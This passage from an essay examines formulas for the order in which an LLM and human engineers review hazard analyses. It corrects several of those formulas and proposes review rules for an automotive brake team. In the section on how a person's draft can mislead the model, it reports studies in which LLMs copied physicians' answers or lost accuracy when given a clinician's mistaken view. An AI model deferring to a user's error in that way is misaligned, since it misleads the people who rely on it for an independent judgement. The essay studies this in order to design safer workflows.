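### Checking the formulas

Siddique also gives a threshold for *m* above which one reviewer working model-first does at least as well as a person alone:

*h*(1 − *at*) / (1 − *ath*)

The paper gives the result as 0.74, but with its own values the formula gives 0.85 × 0.8992 / 0.9143, or about 0.84. An LLM that found 74% of the issues would bring the final result only to 0.76, well short of the person's 0.85. The correction strengthens Siddique's warning, because the LLM has to be almost as good as the person before model-first work reaches 0.85.

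The comparison between the orders is less fair than it looks, because the 0.88 for independent work assumes three people while the 0.68 for model-first work assumes one. With three reviewers, model-first work rises to 0.73. With one person, independent work falls to 0.84, which is impossible because the person alone finds 0.85 and the combined list includes everything the person found. The formula subtracts shared blind spots even though they are already among the 15% of issues the person misses. If the misses were unrelated, one person and the LLM would together find 95%.

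Siddique also treats time inconsistently. In the description, time cuts affect the person's draft in the human-first order, but the calculation leaves them out. The next table applies the formulas to one person in every order, with the full time and with 60% of it.

| Working order | Full time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Independent work | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Auxiliary tasks only | 0.84 | 0.50 |
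| Human first | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Human-first work is clearly better than model-first work when people have the full time. The two are about equal when people have 60% of the time, and they break even at about 63%. This assumes that people find 60% as many issues in 60% of the time, which is probably too low, because they tend to find the obvious ones early. Still, a company that asks for a human draft and then cuts the schedule could easily lose the benefit.

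The formulas also ignore false alarms. An LLM that listed every imaginable hazard would score 100%, however many were irrelevant. If it proposed 100 additions to the brake analysis and only five were real, reviewers would spend about eight hours rejecting the other 95 at five minutes each, which would leave them less time to search for further issues.

Tufano and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of *a*. Developers who started from GPT-4's review, which had found 42% of the problems, found about 14% of those it had missed. Unaided developers found 50% of all problems, so the estimate is 14 divided by 50, or 0.28. The problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder to find, in which case its effect on the developers was smaller than this suggests. The estimate also comes from code review and mixes a mean with medians, but it is close enough to Siddique's 0.168 to make a strong effect believable.

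### How a person's draft can mislead the model

Human-first work also has a weakness, because the LLM may copy the person. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, saw this in a trial with 70 physicians. They told a customised GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. The list from this independent analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when the LLM had already been given the physician's answer, compared with 3% when it had not.

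Newer models vary widely in how much a user's mistaken view affects their answers. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 model variants 61 difficult medical cases. Including the views of a clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis in the prompt reduced the share of answers containing that diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o lost almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost hardly any. In three models tested, changing the prompt recovered the lost accuracy, and saying that the clinician was uncertain worked best.

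The brake team's safer option is to have the LLM list failure conditions from the customer specification without seeing the engineer's list. Ordinary software or a colleague can then compare the two lists. If neither includes the flat battery, the engineer can show the LLM the engineer's list in a new prompt, say that it is incomplete and ask what is missing.

### When the model should go first

Siddique's formulas also favor model-first work if the LLM alone finds more than about 91% of the issues, given the paper's values. If the LLM finds 95%, model-first work finds 95% of the issues and human-first work only 92%. This is because the person in the human-first order rejects 30% of the LLM's valid additions, while the model-first formula assumes that reviewers keep every valid issue the LLM found.

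The physicians' results are consistent with this. They scored 75% without AI, 85% when they saw the LLM's opinion first and 82% when they answered first and saw it afterwards. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, but physicians who saw the LLM's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and the next steps. The LLM alone scored 87%, so people who changed its answers could improve on its score only a little and could also do worse.

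Tufano and colleagues found much the same when they gave developers a complete list of the planted problems. The developers usually kept the whole list, so their final reviews typically contained every planted problem. They saved no time, because they still had to understand and check each comment.

Adding a person does not guarantee a better result than the AI alone. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that newer reviews of doctors using LLMs also find an average benefit over doctors alone, though the size of the benefit varies with the model and the type of case.

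A team with a very strong LLM has a good case for letting it go first, especially if its reviewers are much weaker than the LLM. But the team has to show that this works for its own task. Medical test cases give the LLM all the information it needs, while the customer specification for the brake doesn't mention the case of a flat battery. An LLM could find 95% of the requirements stated in a document and none of those that depend on unwritten industry knowledge. The brake team could reasonably let the LLM go first for requirements that come straight from the specification and have an engineer go first for failure conditions.

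### Qualifying the way people work

Siddique concludes that companies should qualify the whole workflow instead of the tool. Qualifying a tool means checking whether its output is correct and whether people would catch its errors. A tool that lists only real hazards but leaves out the flat battery has not obviously malfunctioned, yet its list may stop an engineer from thinking of the battery. Two hazard tables can also look identical even though one came from careful thought and the other from light editing of an LLM's draft.

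Siddique therefore suggests that assessors ask in what order the team and the LLM worked on each activity, and where the claims in the analysis came from. If the LLM went first, the team should also show that the LLM meets the threshold.

ISO 26262 already does this in part, since the same brake test generator can be TCL1 or TCL3 depending on how engineers review its output. But its rating doesn't distinguish how well engineers find errors in general from how well they find them after reading an LLM's draft. A supplier might cite years of manual inspection records to support a claim of high error detection. If Siddique is right, those records overstate how well the same engineers will find errors when they read the LLM's draft first.

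An assessor can't apply the threshold yet because there is no standard way to measure framing, attention and self-doubt. The brake team can still test its reviewers without measuring each factor separately, by planting errors and omissions in real batches and counting how many the reviewers find under the working order the team plans to use.

### Rules for the brake team

Reviewers should understand parking brakes and the customer specification. New engineers should inspect some requirements without the LLM before they review its drafts. Since even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions, the team should approve reviewers based on how well they catch planted errors rather than years of service.

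Before the LLM produces anything, the team should schedule time for the reviews and for the engineer to write their own list of failure conditions. If time runs short, the team should properly review as many drafts as it can and hold back the rest. It can save time on well-defined tasks such as sorting user requests, which Dąbrowski and colleagues found gave more reliable results than generating new requirements.

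Where an omission could be dangerous, an engineer should list the failure conditions before seeing the drafts, and the LLM should produce its own list separately.

Reviewers need the authority to reject a whole batch as well as single drafts. Suppose a careful review of the first 40 requirements in a batch of 200 finds four faults. If the reviewer catches 60% of faults, those 40 probably contained six or seven, and all 200 would contain about 33. The team would do better to repair the generator than to keep reviewing. Rejecting a draft should also take no more effort than approving it, because a tired reviewer will approve doubtful drafts if approval takes one click and rejection takes a form and a meeting.

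The team can plant errors in a batch to estimate how many real ones remain after review. If the reviewer finds six of ten planted errors and 12 real ones, the estimated catch rate is 60%, so the batch probably had 20 real errors and eight remain. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate, because the 95% interval for the catch rate is 26% to 88%, which implies between 14 and 46 real errors. If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted errors over several batches, the range narrows to between 17 and 24. Reviewers should know that the team plants errors but not where, and the software must remove any planted errors they miss before the batch enters the baseline. As with the brake tests, the team should also delete some sound requirements to measure separately how often reviewers notice omissions.

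Finally, the team should record every rejection, including rejected LLM suggestions, and the reason for it. A colleague can then check a random sample of 20 rejected suggestions. If six were valid, the reviewers are too dismissive, and the team is losing requirements that the LLM found. The record also helps when a fault appears later. If the brake releases with a flat battery during a road test, the team can look up whether anyone proposed a requirement covering that case and who rejected it.
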